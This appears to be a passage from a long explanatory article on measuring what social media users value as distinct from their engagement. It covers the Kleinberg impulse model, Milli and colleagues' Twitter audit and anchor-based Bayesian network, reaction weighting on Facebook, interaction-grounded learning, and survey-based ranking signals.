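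If the operator then raised Feed B's moreishness, p, to 0.77, the user's value would fall to about −0.15 and the user would stop coming. Engagement rises steadily with p until it drops to zero, so the operator would see its most active users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a value of exactly zero.

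Better analysis of session lengths wouldn't solve this. The formula for engagement is symmetric in p and q, so swapping them doesn't change anything the operator can see in the log. For example, suppose two feeds both have v = 3 and W = 1. The first has a span of 0.75 and a moreishness of 0.5, and the second has a span of 0.5 and a moreishness of 0.75. Both produce sessions of 5 items on average, with the same distribution of lengths, but the first gives the user a value of 7 and the second a value of 1.

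Other data can distinguish Feed A from Feed B. The simplest is the user's own report of how long she had wanted to stay. She wanted 5 items and saw 5.25 with Feed A, and she wanted 4 and saw 7 with Feed B. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making the difference between items seen and items wanted the new target, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted use.

The operator could also ask people how worthwhile a session was and compare short sessions with long ones. In the model, the average value for sessions of different lengths is:

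| Items in the session | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 11.4 | −0.6 |

Users who spend a long time on Feed A are usually interested throughout, while those who spend a long time on Feed B often stay because they can't stop.

The operator can also learn from return visits, which it already records. On a day when the user has something slightly better to do, say W = 1.1, Feed A is still worth opening and Feed B isn't. The operator can see this difference by counting how many users turn up each day, but not by looking only at the sessions that take place. Another test is to have the app suggest a break at a random point. The break reaches a user who has already had enough about 5% of the time with Feed A and 43% of the time with Feed B, so presumably many more people would leave at the break with Feed B.

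None of these methods requires a survey answer for every item. A few thousand answers might be enough to show how well engagement reflects what people want from one kind of content, and the operator could then use its behavioural data accordingly. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing categories. If turning on autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish.

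The model also shows that if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the feed with the most engagement is close to the best one for the user. Both conditions matter. Even without impulse (p = 0), engagement can mislead when some content is more valuable than the rest, as in the case of the dripping tap. If W = 1, a feed with v = 3 and q = 0.5 holds a user for 2 items and gives her a value of 4, while a feed with v = 1.2 and q = 0.9 holds her for 10 items and gives her a value of 2.

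Moreish content can also be more valuable. Suppose v = 1.8 + p, with q = 0.75 and W = 1. The user's value then rises with engagement from 3.2 at p = 0 to 4.2 at p = 0.5, after which it falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.87. A test that found engagement and satisfaction rising together at low p would therefore be little evidence of what happens at high p.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's judgment as what the user really wants, which is debatable. A user who opens an app to read about pensions and spends half an hour laughing at comedy clips instead may decide that the clips were the better choice. The model rules this out because it gives no value to anything she watches after system 2 is done. It also assumes that she can foresee how much time she will lose. If she underestimates it, she may keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off, so her return visits are weaker evidence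 of its value. The model shows that engagement and value can diverge, and in what ways, but measuring how far they diverge on real platforms requires field data.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with what users said they wanted. Between February 11 and 27, 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online service for paid research tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, in reverse chronological order. The user's choice of whom to follow therefore can't fully explain differences between the two lists.

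Participants judged all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it (yes, indifferent or no) and rated the author's emotions and their own. If a tweet was political, they also rated its slant and said whether it was hostile to the other side and how it made them feel about people on the left and on the right. People could take part up to four times. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in a preprint with the same title, report 1,730 usable responses.

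The team reports each effect as a fraction of a standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the averages for different users varied in the chronological timeline. Positive numbers mean that the engagement ranking scored higher:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | |
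| Hostility towards the other side | 0.24 | |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 | |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | 0.08 | |
| Wish to see tweets like it | 0.06 | −0.18 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. In the audit, users were only slightly more likely to say they wanted the tweets the engagement ranking selected, and they were less likely to say so when the tweets were political.

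In the raw averages, about 8.5% of tweets in the chronological timeline expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 11.6% in the engagement timeline. On a scale from −1 (no) to 1 (yes), participants' wish to see similar political tweets was 0.519 for the chronological timeline and 0.465 for the engagement timeline. Participants still wanted most of the political tweets that the ranking chose, but the chronological timeline did somewhat better, even though it is not based on predictions of what they would like.

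These results count against the claim that engagement ranking gives people what they would choose on reflection, at least for politics. A defender of behavioural data could reply that the survey answers are the distorted measure. Some people may enjoy a political fight without liking to admit it, and questions about anger and hostility in the same survey may have made participants more disapproving. About 15% of completed surveys also failed an attention check. But participants reported that the engagement timeline made them angrier, sadder and more anxious, as well as happier. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms favour whatever brings users back.

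The audit's participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats. The chronological timeline is also an imperfect baseline, because recommendations influence whom people follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed engaged more and moved towards more conservative political positions. They were more likely to follow conservative activists, and switching back to the chronological feed had little effect on whom people followed, according to Nature Asia. If follow lists already reflect the algorithm's influence, the audit may understate the algorithm's effect.

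### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the survey answers to simulate a different ranking. They scored each tweet 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent or −1 for no, and selected the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly twenty that each participant had judged, breaking ties at random. Compared with the engagement timeline, the simulated timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

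However, almost all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because the new timeline contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the new timeline and the engagement timeline. People seem to object to hostility mainly when they are its target, so ranking by their stated wishes could make their feeds more one-sided.

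This finding conflicts with a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss. In that study, engagement ranking increased users' exposure to their own group, defined by race or religion, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. One explanation is that people favour their own race or religion on impulse and correct for it on reflection, but favour their own party even on reflection. In the Kleinberg model's terms, system 2 would then be partisan too, and asking people for their considered opinions wouldn't remove the bias.

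The simulation gave a better result when the team broke ties between tweets with the same score by preferring the one without hostility. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The rule could have such a large effect because ties were common. An average answer of about 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1 means that at least half the answers were yes, so many participants must have had about ten or more tweets with the top score. The rule adds a social goal that the participants hadn't expressed, without showing them tweets they had rated lower.

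The simulation could draw on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform choosing from millions might find civil posts by political opponents that users would be glad to see. Some platforms already combine predicted survey answers with engagement in their rankings, but that doesn't show what a feed would look like if its ranking depended mostly on those predictions.

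### When engagement and satisfaction agree

More recent studies find both agreement and conflict, depending on the behaviour and on how researchers ask. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults curated news feeds from a limited pool of articles. Their rankings had less in common with the ranking that maximized engagement than random rankings did, which means that the articles they put near the top tended to be far down in the engagement ranking. The engagement ranking also put less trustworthy and credible articles in its first few places. However, some participants may have built the feed they thought they ought to read, and someone who picks serious news for researchers might not open it when tired in the evening.

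People may not like a feed built from their own description of an ideal one. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compares two ways of asking for that description. Participants who were interviewed preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48% of the time and preferred the baseline 29% of the time. With a structured manual method, the figures were 33% and 28%, which is not a clear difference. Any advantage of using stated preferences can therefore depend on how people are asked.

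Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes a field experiment that measured enjoyment during ordinary use of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to very frequent posters and toxic posts and more to constructive dialogue. The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content relative to the chronological feed, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

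But the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. The experiment therefore shows that a feed can contain much less outrage without making people enjoy the platform less, not that people engage more while enjoying it less. Milli and colleagues cite a similar result for Twitter, where people liked and shared just as much after Piccardi's team moved hostile posts down the feed. In both cases, engagement conflicted with other goals less than critics and companies often assume, at least over a few weeks.

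How well behaviour reflects what people want depends a lot on which behaviour the operator counts. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in autumn 2024. They used a language model to rate how strongly posts expressed each of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and compared the ratings with the values participants said they held. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. Posts from the accounts participants followed agreed with their values fairly well (0.30). The values that X's algorithm amplified went slightly against participants' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

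Likes and reposts could hardly be the cause, because they agreed with people's stated values:

| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replies | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replies had almost no relation to what people said they valued, which fits the objection that people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but under Twitter's revised 2023 weights they would supply between half and two thirds of the total score from the three actions. X may have used different weights by the time of the study, but the calculation shows that a formula can depend mostly on its least informative signal.

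Epstein and colleagues propose that this creates a loop, in which Democrats argue with posts they object to and X then shows them more. They haven't tested this causally, and they have little evidence on replies, since the engagement data covers 961 actions by 149 people and probably includes only about 65 replies. A post can also match a person's values without satisfying them, since someone can care deeply about nature and not want to read about it after work.

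Still, the pattern fits the Kleinberg model. Following an account or reposting to one's friends usually takes a moment's thought, and these behaviours matched what people said they valued. A heated reply takes less thought, and watching the next video may take none. Kuaishou's data partly supports this, since people there engaged more with videos they said had satisfied them. An operator with no survey data would do better to trust deliberate signals over reactive ones, and could use one deliberate signal as an anchor for interpreting the rest.

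## Inferring value from many behaviours and one anchor

Twitter users could click "See less often" on a recommended tweet. Few people would do that to a tweet they were glad to get, so this is one of the rare behaviours whose relation to value a designer can claim to know. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli et al., 2021) uses such a behaviour, called an anchor, to estimate how much evidence of value all the other behaviours provide.

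In their model, V is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if she doesn't. V is a latent variable, which means that nobody observes it and the model has to infer it from other data. The objective is P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given everything she did with it. An operator can calculate this for past recommendations and train its ranking model to predict it for new ones, instead of a weighted sum of likes and replies. A reply then counts only to the extent that it is evidence of value, which can depend on what else the user did.

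Researchers had already used anchors with medical records. Milli and colleagues say their approach is closest to *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models* (Halpern, Horng and Sontag, 2016), which infers patients' conditions from the observations in their records. A diagnosis code may make it almost certain that a patient has a disease, but a patient without the code may still have it. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) describes anchors as noisy labels of this one-sided kind. "See less often" is similar, because many people who dislike a tweet scroll past it without clicking the button.

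### Solving for value

Items can be grouped by how users behaved with them, for instance by opening the item, watching its video and leaving. Suppose that within one such group, users click "See less often" on 20% of the items they don't value and never on items they do. If the observed rate for the group is 5%, a quarter of the items must be unvalued, since a quarter of 20% is 5%, and the other 75% are valued.

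In general, let q be the share of valued items, r₁ the click rate on valued items, r₀ the click rate on unvalued ones and s the observed rate. Then:

s = r₁ × q + r₀ × (1 − q)

q = (r₀ − s) / (r₀ − r₁)

If users also click "See less often" on 2% of the items they value, perhaps by mistake, an observed rate of 5% gives q = 0.15 / 0.18, or 83%. With the same two rates, an observed rate of 1% would give 106% valued and −6% unvalued. No mixture of items with click rates of 2% and 20% can have an overall rate of 1%, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong, unless the sample is too small. Negative probabilities are therefore a useful warning, but some errors don't produce them. If users never clicked on valued items and clicked on 10% of unvalued ones, an observed rate of 5% would mean that only half the items were valued, but a designer who assumed a 20% rate for unvalued items would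 calculate 75%.

Milli and colleagues write the problem as two equations, one for the items that drew the click and one for the items that didn't. The two unknowns are the amounts of unvalued and valued items. With the rates of 20% and 2%, the coefficients are:

| | Unvalued items | Valued items |
|---|---|---|
| "See less often" not clicked | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| "See less often" clicked | 0.20 | 0.02 |

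A two-by-two system has a unique solution unless its determinant is zero, and here the determinant is r₁ − r₀. The designer can therefore solve for value whenever users treat valued and unvalued items differently. If both rates were 5%, the observed rate would be 5% for any mixture of valued and unvalued items.

A small difference between the rates is enough in theory, but it makes the answer sensitive to errors in the observed rate. If the rates are 20% and zero, an error of 0.1 percentage points moves the answer by half a point, while if they are 1% and zero, the same error moves it by 10 points. Few people use a button like "See less often", so an operator needs a lot of data.

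### Three assumptions about the anchor

The calculation needs the two click rates for every pattern of behaviour. Twitter's data included 14 behaviours besides the anchor, which makes up to 16,384 patterns, and nobody could supply that many rates by hand. Milli and colleagues reduce the number with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. A variable at the start of an arrow is a parent, and the one at the end is its child. They then make three assumptions about the anchor:

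1. It is sensitive to value. Whatever else the user did, the probability that she clicks the anchor differs between items she values and items she doesn't.
2. It has no children, so no other behaviour depends on it.
3. It is conditionally independent on one side. Once the user has clicked the anchor, its other parents add no information about whether she values the item.

Sensitivity to value keeps the determinant away from zero. If the anchor has no children, its click rate depends only on its parents, which in the Twitter model are value and three behaviours. The designer then needs rates for eight patterns of behaviour instead of 16,384. Milli and colleagues justify assuming the anchor has no children by noting that strong feedback is usually the last thing a user does with an item. The assumption might fail if somebody clicks "See less often" several times without effect, then gives up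 and turns off notifications.

One-sided independence means that a person who clicked "See less often" after reading a tweet and one who clicked it at once are equally unlikely to value the tweet. P(V = 1 | anchor) is therefore the same whatever else the person did, and Milli and colleagues set it to zero for "See less often". They make no such assumption about people who don't click. Halpern and colleagues make the stricter assumption that the anchor is independent of all other observations once the true condition is known.

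With these assumptions, the designer can work out the missing rates. Suppose users opened 1,000 items, didn't value 350 of them, and clicked "See less often" on 14. All 14 must be among the 350, so users clicked "See less often" on 4% of the unvalued items they opened. Now suppose that among the opened items users also replied to, they clicked it on 0.4%. That is a tenth of 4%, so a tenth of these items are unvalued and 90% are valued. The example assumes the figure of 350, but nobody can observe it, so Milli and colleagues have to estimate it from other data.

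The network is meant to allow for differences in how likely people are to click "See less often" in different situations. Predicting who will click and ranking by that alone may seem simpler, but it doesn't allow for these differences. *Phenotyping with Positive Unlabelled Learning for Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2022) uses the equivalent method for patients who lack a particular disease code, ranking them by how strongly the rest of their record predicts it. This gives the right order if doctors are equally likely to record the code for every patient who has the disease. The corresponding condition was false on Twitter, because people were more likely to click "See less often" after they had opened a notification.

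### Twitter's notifications

Milli and colleagues tested the method on notifications that Twitter's algorithms had chosen, such as "Users A, B, C just liked User Z's tweet". Their data covered all interactions that millions of users had with these notifications over three days. People could open a notification from their phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab. They could then like, repost, quote or reply to the tweet, follow its link or watch its video. Twitter also recorded whether they stayed on the tweet for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds and whether they then spent a long time active in the app. If someone turned off all notifications, Twitter attributed this to every algorithmic notification the person had seen within a day.

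Users could click "See less often" only in the tab. If someone saw a notification on her phone and never visited the tab, her probability of clicking "See less often" was zero whether or not she valued the tweet, so the anchor gives no information about value in those cases.

The team compared three networks. Naive Bayes, the simplest, treats every behaviour as dependent on value alone. A second network adds prerequisites, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The full model also has arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often". All three start from a prior probability of 0.5, meaning that half of all notifications are valued, so a result above 0.5 makes a behaviour evidence of value:

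| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Without arrows to the anchor | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned off notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicked in the tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened from the phone | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Long activity in the app | −1.092 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watched the video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Stayed over 6 seconds | −0.525 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Followed the link | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
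| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Stayed over 12 seconds | −0.254 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Liked | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Reposted | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stayed over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Milli and colleagues replace negative results with zero, so naive Bayes gives zero for eight of the 13 behaviours. If half of all notifications are unvalued and users click the anchor, "See less often", only on those, they must click it on unvalued notifications at twice the average rate. Any behaviour accompanied by anchor clicks at more than twice the average rate therefore gets a negative score. A click in the tab scores −1.194, which means that people who clicked on a notification there used "See less often" about 4.4 times as often as the average recipient. This is presumably largely because the average includes everyone who never visited the tab and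 so never saw the button.

The network with prerequisites removes most of the negative results. But every behaviour except quoting, reposting, liking and replying still scores below 0.5, which would imply that watching the video is a sign that the user did not want it. The team found that people often clicked on a notification to learn what it was before deciding that they wanted fewer like it. The added arrows allow for this, and in the full model every behaviour except turning off notifications scores above 0.5.

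The full model also accounts for combinations of behaviour. Long activity in the app gives 0.906 after opening a notification from the phone, but only 0.641 after a click in the tab. This makes sense because someone already in the app may have stayed for other reasons. A weighted sum can't represent this difference without a separate term for each combination.

The 0.932 for a reply is harder to accept. Epstein and colleagues found that replies on X had almost no relation to what users said they valued. Notifications differ from feeds, and may well come from someone the user likes talking to. But the network could also produce a high score for hostile replies. It assumes that users who open a tweet they don't value are equally likely to click "See less often" whether or not they reply. Someone who has just told the author he is wrong may feel no need to click it. Suppose users don't value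 half the tweets they reply to, and click "See less often" on 2% of those, compared with 20% of unvalued tweets in general. The click rate across all the tweets they reply to is then 1%, and the network would estimate that 95% of the replies were to valued tweets.

The same doubt applies to the score of 0.991 for staying longer than 20 seconds, which is higher than the score for a like. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people keep watching moreish content after they stop getting anything from it. If they don't complain about it, an anchor based on complaints will count it as valuable.

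### What the designer still decides

According to the paper's summary, the designer specifies only the anchor and the structure of the network. Both choices affect the scores considerably. If Twitter had used its report button as the anchor, "value" would have meant something closer to "not abusive", and dull tweets would have scored well. The network's structure matters as much. With the same data and anchor, adding two arrows to the network roughly doubled the score for a click, from 0.316 to 0.652.

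The calculation also requires a prior, the share of all items that users value. Milli and colleagues chose 0.5 and argue that the choice matters little because it only rescales the results. With a prior of 0.8 and everything else fixed, Bayes' rule would raise the score for a click from 0.652 to 0.88 and for a reply from 0.932 to 0.98, but the reply would still rank higher. The prior matters more if the operator adds the result to other terms in a ranking score, as in the examples with survey predictions, because the size of the differences between results then also affects the ranking.

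The designer also has to know how often users click on and open notifications they value, compared with ones they don't. The 350 unvalued items in the example above come from these rates. Milli and colleagues estimate the rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assume that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithmic ones, and that the two sets differ only in how many valuable notifications they contain.

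Suppose users click on 7% of random notifications and 10% of algorithmic ones, and that they value half of the algorithmic ones. If they value none of the random notifications, the click rate for unvalued notifications is 7%. Unvalued notifications then account for 3.5 of the 10 percentage points in the algorithmic click rate, and valued ones account for the other 6.5, so the probability that a clicked algorithmic notification is valued is 0.65. However, nobody measured whether users value none of the random notifications. If they valued 20% of them, the same click rates would give a probability of 0.75, and if they valued 30%, it would be 0.875.

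These hypothetical click rates give almost exactly the published score for a click, without using "See less often". In the full model, clicking and opening are parents of the anchor, so their scores come from comparing random and algorithmic notifications. The arrows that allow for people's curiosity therefore also changed where these two estimates come from. The anchor still determines how the scores for replies, likes and the rest differ from these starting points.

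Milli and colleagues call the comparison a heuristic for rough estimates and warn that it needs care. If Twitter's algorithm chose notifications to get clicks, users would click on more of them for reasons unrelated to value. The method would count those extra clicks as evidence of value and so favour clickbait, even though it was meant to separate value from engagement.

### Evidence that the measure is valid

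Because they expect value to differ from engagement, Milli and colleagues did not evaluate their measure by whether it increased engagement. They turned to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a handbook whose 2014 edition lists five kinds of evidence for validity, and applied them to recommenders:

| Kind of evidence | Question about a measure of value | In the 2021 study |
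|---|---|---|
| Content | Are the recorded behaviours rich enough to capture value? | Discussed |
| Cognitive processes | Do users act for the reasons the designer assumes? | Discussed |
| Internal structure | Do the behaviours relate to value as theory predicts? | Tested |
| Relations with other variables | Does the measure agree with surveys, and is it unaffected by, say, an author's race or sex? | Discussed |
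| Consequences | What happens to users when the platform ranks by the measure? | Discussed |

For content, the paper advises giving users better ways to respond, because no statistical method could recover a worthwhile notion of value from clicks alone. For cognitive processes, it suggests studies like those in which pupils think aloud during a reading test, which can reveal that they choose the longest answer without reading the text. Such a study might have shown whether people who clicked "See less often" always meant "I don't want this" or sometimes meant "not again today".

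To test the model's internal structure, the team checked whether every behaviour except turning off notifications raised the probability of value, and whether stronger signals such as likes scored higher than clicks. The full model passed, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team added the two arrows after the previous network failed the same test. The way people used the button gave the team an independent reason to add them, but a model revised until its results look sensible can be expected to pass.

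The researchers did not ask users which notifications they valued, and the paper reports no experiment in which Twitter ranked by the new measure, so it gives no estimate of how often the model is wrong. Researchers, including Milli, have since collected some evidence of these kinds, but not for the anchor model. Li and colleagues compared Kuaishou's questionnaire with viewers' behaviour, and Milli and colleagues asked users what they wanted to see in the later audit of Twitter.

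### Simple weights with an anchor

The anchor method did not replace weighted sums. When Twitter published its code two years later, the main feed still used weights that engineers had set by hand, and X's feed still did in August 2026. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) gives two reasons why simple weights have lasted. Designers can easily understand and adjust them, and people may be better than latent-variable models at anticipating how creators will respond to a new objective.

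An anchor can also help choose such weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg used data on about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, with counts of six reactions: like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. They assumed that a "love" reaction showed a user valued the link, and measured the value of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They describe this as a simplified version of the 2021 method.

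They found that the weights should also reflect how precisely a system can predict each reaction. In their model, the best weight for a user is proportional to the reaction's value as evidence divided by the variance of its prediction. If likes have a correlation of 0.8 with "love" and a variance of 4, and wows have a correlation of 0.4 and a variance of 1, their weights are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.4, so a wow gets twice the weight of a like although it is weaker evidence. On the Facebook data, accounting for variance put the most weight on loves and wows instead of loves and likes.

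The team calculated weights from each month of 2017 and used them to rank the following month's links. The weights that allowed for variance produced more user value than weights based on correlation alone, and more than Facebook's own weights, which counted each reaction other than a like as five likes. This result is partly circular, because the team also used correlation with "love" to define user value. More convincingly, the top links contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites, according to fact-checkers' ratings and expert assessments that were not used to set the weights. The designer's common-sense choice of anchor therefore agreed with outside evidence, at least for shared links.

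### Indifference and personal habits

A binary V counts both indifference and active dislike as "not valued", although people react to the two very differently. Suppose that among items with one pattern of behaviour, users value 30%, are indifferent to 60% and dislike 10%. If they click "See less often" on 20% of the items they dislike and on nothing else, the observed rate is 2%. A designer who assumes that users click it on 20% of all unvalued items will conclude that 90% of the items are valued.

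*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) reports a related problem in practice. In interaction-grounded learning, a system gets no direct signal of whether it has succeeded and has to infer this from people's reactions. The team applied two versions of the method to data from an image-recommendation service with hundreds of millions of users. The version that classed users as either satisfied or not drew about 34% more dislikes than the service's existing system. It had sometimes treated dislikes as a success, because users ignore most items and a dislike is about as hard to obtain as a like. The other version, which added a third state for indifference, did not clearly differ from the existing system on clicks, likes or dislikes.

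Matching the existing system is still an achievement, because that system combined the signals with a hand-made formula, while the new one had to infer what they meant. It does this by guessing from a user's reaction which item she saw. Suppose a service shows a user one of ten images at random, so each has a 10% probability before she reacts. If people like her use a laughing symbol much more often for one image than for the others, a laugh might raise that image's probability to 35%. The method assumes that a user expresses satisfaction in the same way whatever the item, so a reaction can help with the guess only if it reflects how she felt. When the probability more than doubles, as here, the method infers that she was not indifferent.

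A strong reaction may be good or bad, and the system needs something like an anchor to tell which. Maghakian and colleagues use a definitely negative signal, such as a dislike, as the anchor. They also have to choose a figure for how often dissatisfied users give that signal, like the 20% in the "See less often" example. Their method reduces the need for hand-made formulas but still depends on the designer's assumptions.

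It improves on the Twitter model by learning each user's habits separately. People differ greatly in how readily they complain, but the Twitter model has no variable for the type of user, so it overvalues tweets that appeal mainly to people who never use "See less often." In one simulation, Maghakian and colleagues gave 100 users 100 words for expressing approval or disapproval, and half the users meant the opposite of the other half. The method sorted both the users and the words into the correct groups.

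This approach assumes that a person's reactions mean the same thing whatever the content. The assumption fails when someone uses a crying symbol for both a friend's sad news and a disappointing film. Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge that reactions can depend on content, but say that the problem becomes intractable if they may depend on user and content in any way. Later work has kept the assumption. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) proves limits on how far such a system can fall short of the best policy, and *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to multi-step interactions with a reward at the end.

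### Three kinds of value on YouTube Shorts

*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a recent paper from Google, applies the latent-variable approach on a much larger scale, to YouTube Shorts, the platform's short-video feed. For each user and video, its model infers how much the user will consume, how actively she will respond, and valence, meaning whether her response will be favourable or unfavourable. The model needs the last two quantities because consumption is the same whether a user who watches to the end then scrolls on, presses like or presses dislike.

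Latent quantities are unlabelled, so a model can confuse them or reverse a scale. Chang and colleagues prevent this by connecting each kind of feedback to only some of the quantities. In their model, viewing time depends on consumption, while likes, dislikes and survey answers depend on both activity and valence. The survey answers and negative feedback fix which end of the valence scale is favourable. Unlike the Twitter anchor, they do not fix a probability, and the model's score has no natural unit.

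A separate part of the model predicts feedback only from the video's length, the circumstances of the session and the user's general habits. The three latent quantities account for the rest, which partly corrects for differences in personal habits. Suppose one user likes 20% of the videos she watches and another likes 1%, and their chances of liking a particular video are 30% and 3%. The first user is far more likely to press like, but her odds are only 1.7 times their usual level, while the second user's are 3.1 times theirs. The model therefore treats the second user's 3% chance as the stronger sign of preference.

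The baseline can also remove too much. If people enjoy longer videos more, the baseline will attribute their extra viewing to length, and the latent quantities won't contain it. Chang and colleagues report as a success that their consumption score stays roughly level across videos of different lengths, but that is the right result only if length has no effect on value.

For ranking, they use consumption and valence but not activity, because a strong response may be favourable or hostile. Twitter's weighted sum instead gave every reply a high positive weight.

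The model predicted likes considerably better than YouTube's existing system, scoring 0.319 against 0.252 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1. For dislikes, the scores were 0.0054 and 0.0038. Both are tiny, partly because dislikes are so rare, and they show how little evidence the model has where it most needs an anchor. When the team trained the model three times from scratch, liked videos and videos that drew negative feedback differed by 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations in valence each time. Because the model had learned from those same responses, this result is better evidence that it is stable than that it is valid.

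The new element is a 14-day experiment on YouTube Shorts that tested the effects of using the model. The model raised what Chang and colleagues call the primary viewer enjoyment metric by 2.67%, without significant changes in the measures that YouTube watches for harmful side effects. They don't explain how the metric measures enjoyment, so the figure is hard to interpret. If the metric relies on the same signals as the model, the result is closer to a successful prediction than to an independent check. Two weeks is also too short to find out whether people later regret the time they spent.

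Two other lines of research use evidence from outside the session. *System-2 Recommenders*, a 2024 paper from Meta by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, models when users return to the platform in order to separate utility from engagement. The idea is that impulse can keep someone watching, while returning is more of a decision, although habit also brings people back. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) divides an item's appeal into enrichment and temptation and proposes estimating both from behaviour and explicit feedback. Some of that feedback is about what users could be doing instead of using the platform, which logs of likes, replies and "See less often" clicks don't record.

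## Asking people: surveys, human labels and labels by language models

Surveys such as Facebook's "worth your time" question and YouTube's questions about satisfaction cover a tiny share of what people see, so the operator has to infer from a few answers how people would respond to everything else. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) brings together much of the public evidence on how well this works. It followed a one-day workshop with people from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items. Outsiders can't check everything in the paper, because some of it comes from unnamed companies and some from leaked Facebook documents.

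### From a few answers to a score for every item

A platform turns a survey into a ranking signal in five steps:

1. It picks a random sample of users and of the items they see. Likes and comments often come mostly from a small, very active minority, and a random sample avoids that bias, at least until some people decline to answer.
2. It asks about one item at a time, for example whether a post was worth the user's time.
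3. Engineers train a model to predict the answers from the item's content, the user's history and other people's reactions to the item.
4. The model predicts an answer for every user and every candidate item, and the ranking formula adds the prediction to its other terms.
5. The platform collects fresh answers, which the model has not seen, and compares them with the predictions.

The user's own reaction to the item can't help at the fourth step, because she hasn't seen the item yet. A very small model might use only two inputs: F, the share of earlier viewers who finished the video, and C, a classifier's estimate of the probability that it is clickbait. Suppose fitting the model to the survey answers gives:

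z = −0.5 + 1.5 × F − 2 × C

probability of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For video A, with F = 0.8 and C = 0.1, z is 0.5 and the probability is 0.62. For video B, with F = 0.9 and C = 0.7, z is −0.55 and the probability is 0.37. More people finish B, but the model has learned from the survey that people who finish clickbait are often dissatisfied with it. YouTube uses a deep neural network for the same purpose and predicts survey answers for everyone, including people it never surveyed.

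At the fifth step, about 62% of people who see videos with a score of 0.62 should say yes. But an overall check can miss important errors. If the model predicts 60% for both cat videos and political videos, and the true figures are 70% and 50%, the errors cancel out when viewers watch both kinds equally. Several platforms at the workshop had found that the same model performed differently on cats and on politics, or for different users, and might need extra survey answers where it performed badly.

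### A proxy for a proxy

A survey answer is a proxy for what the item was worth to the user. A prediction of that answer is a proxy for the proxy, and it can be wrong even if everyone answers honestly.

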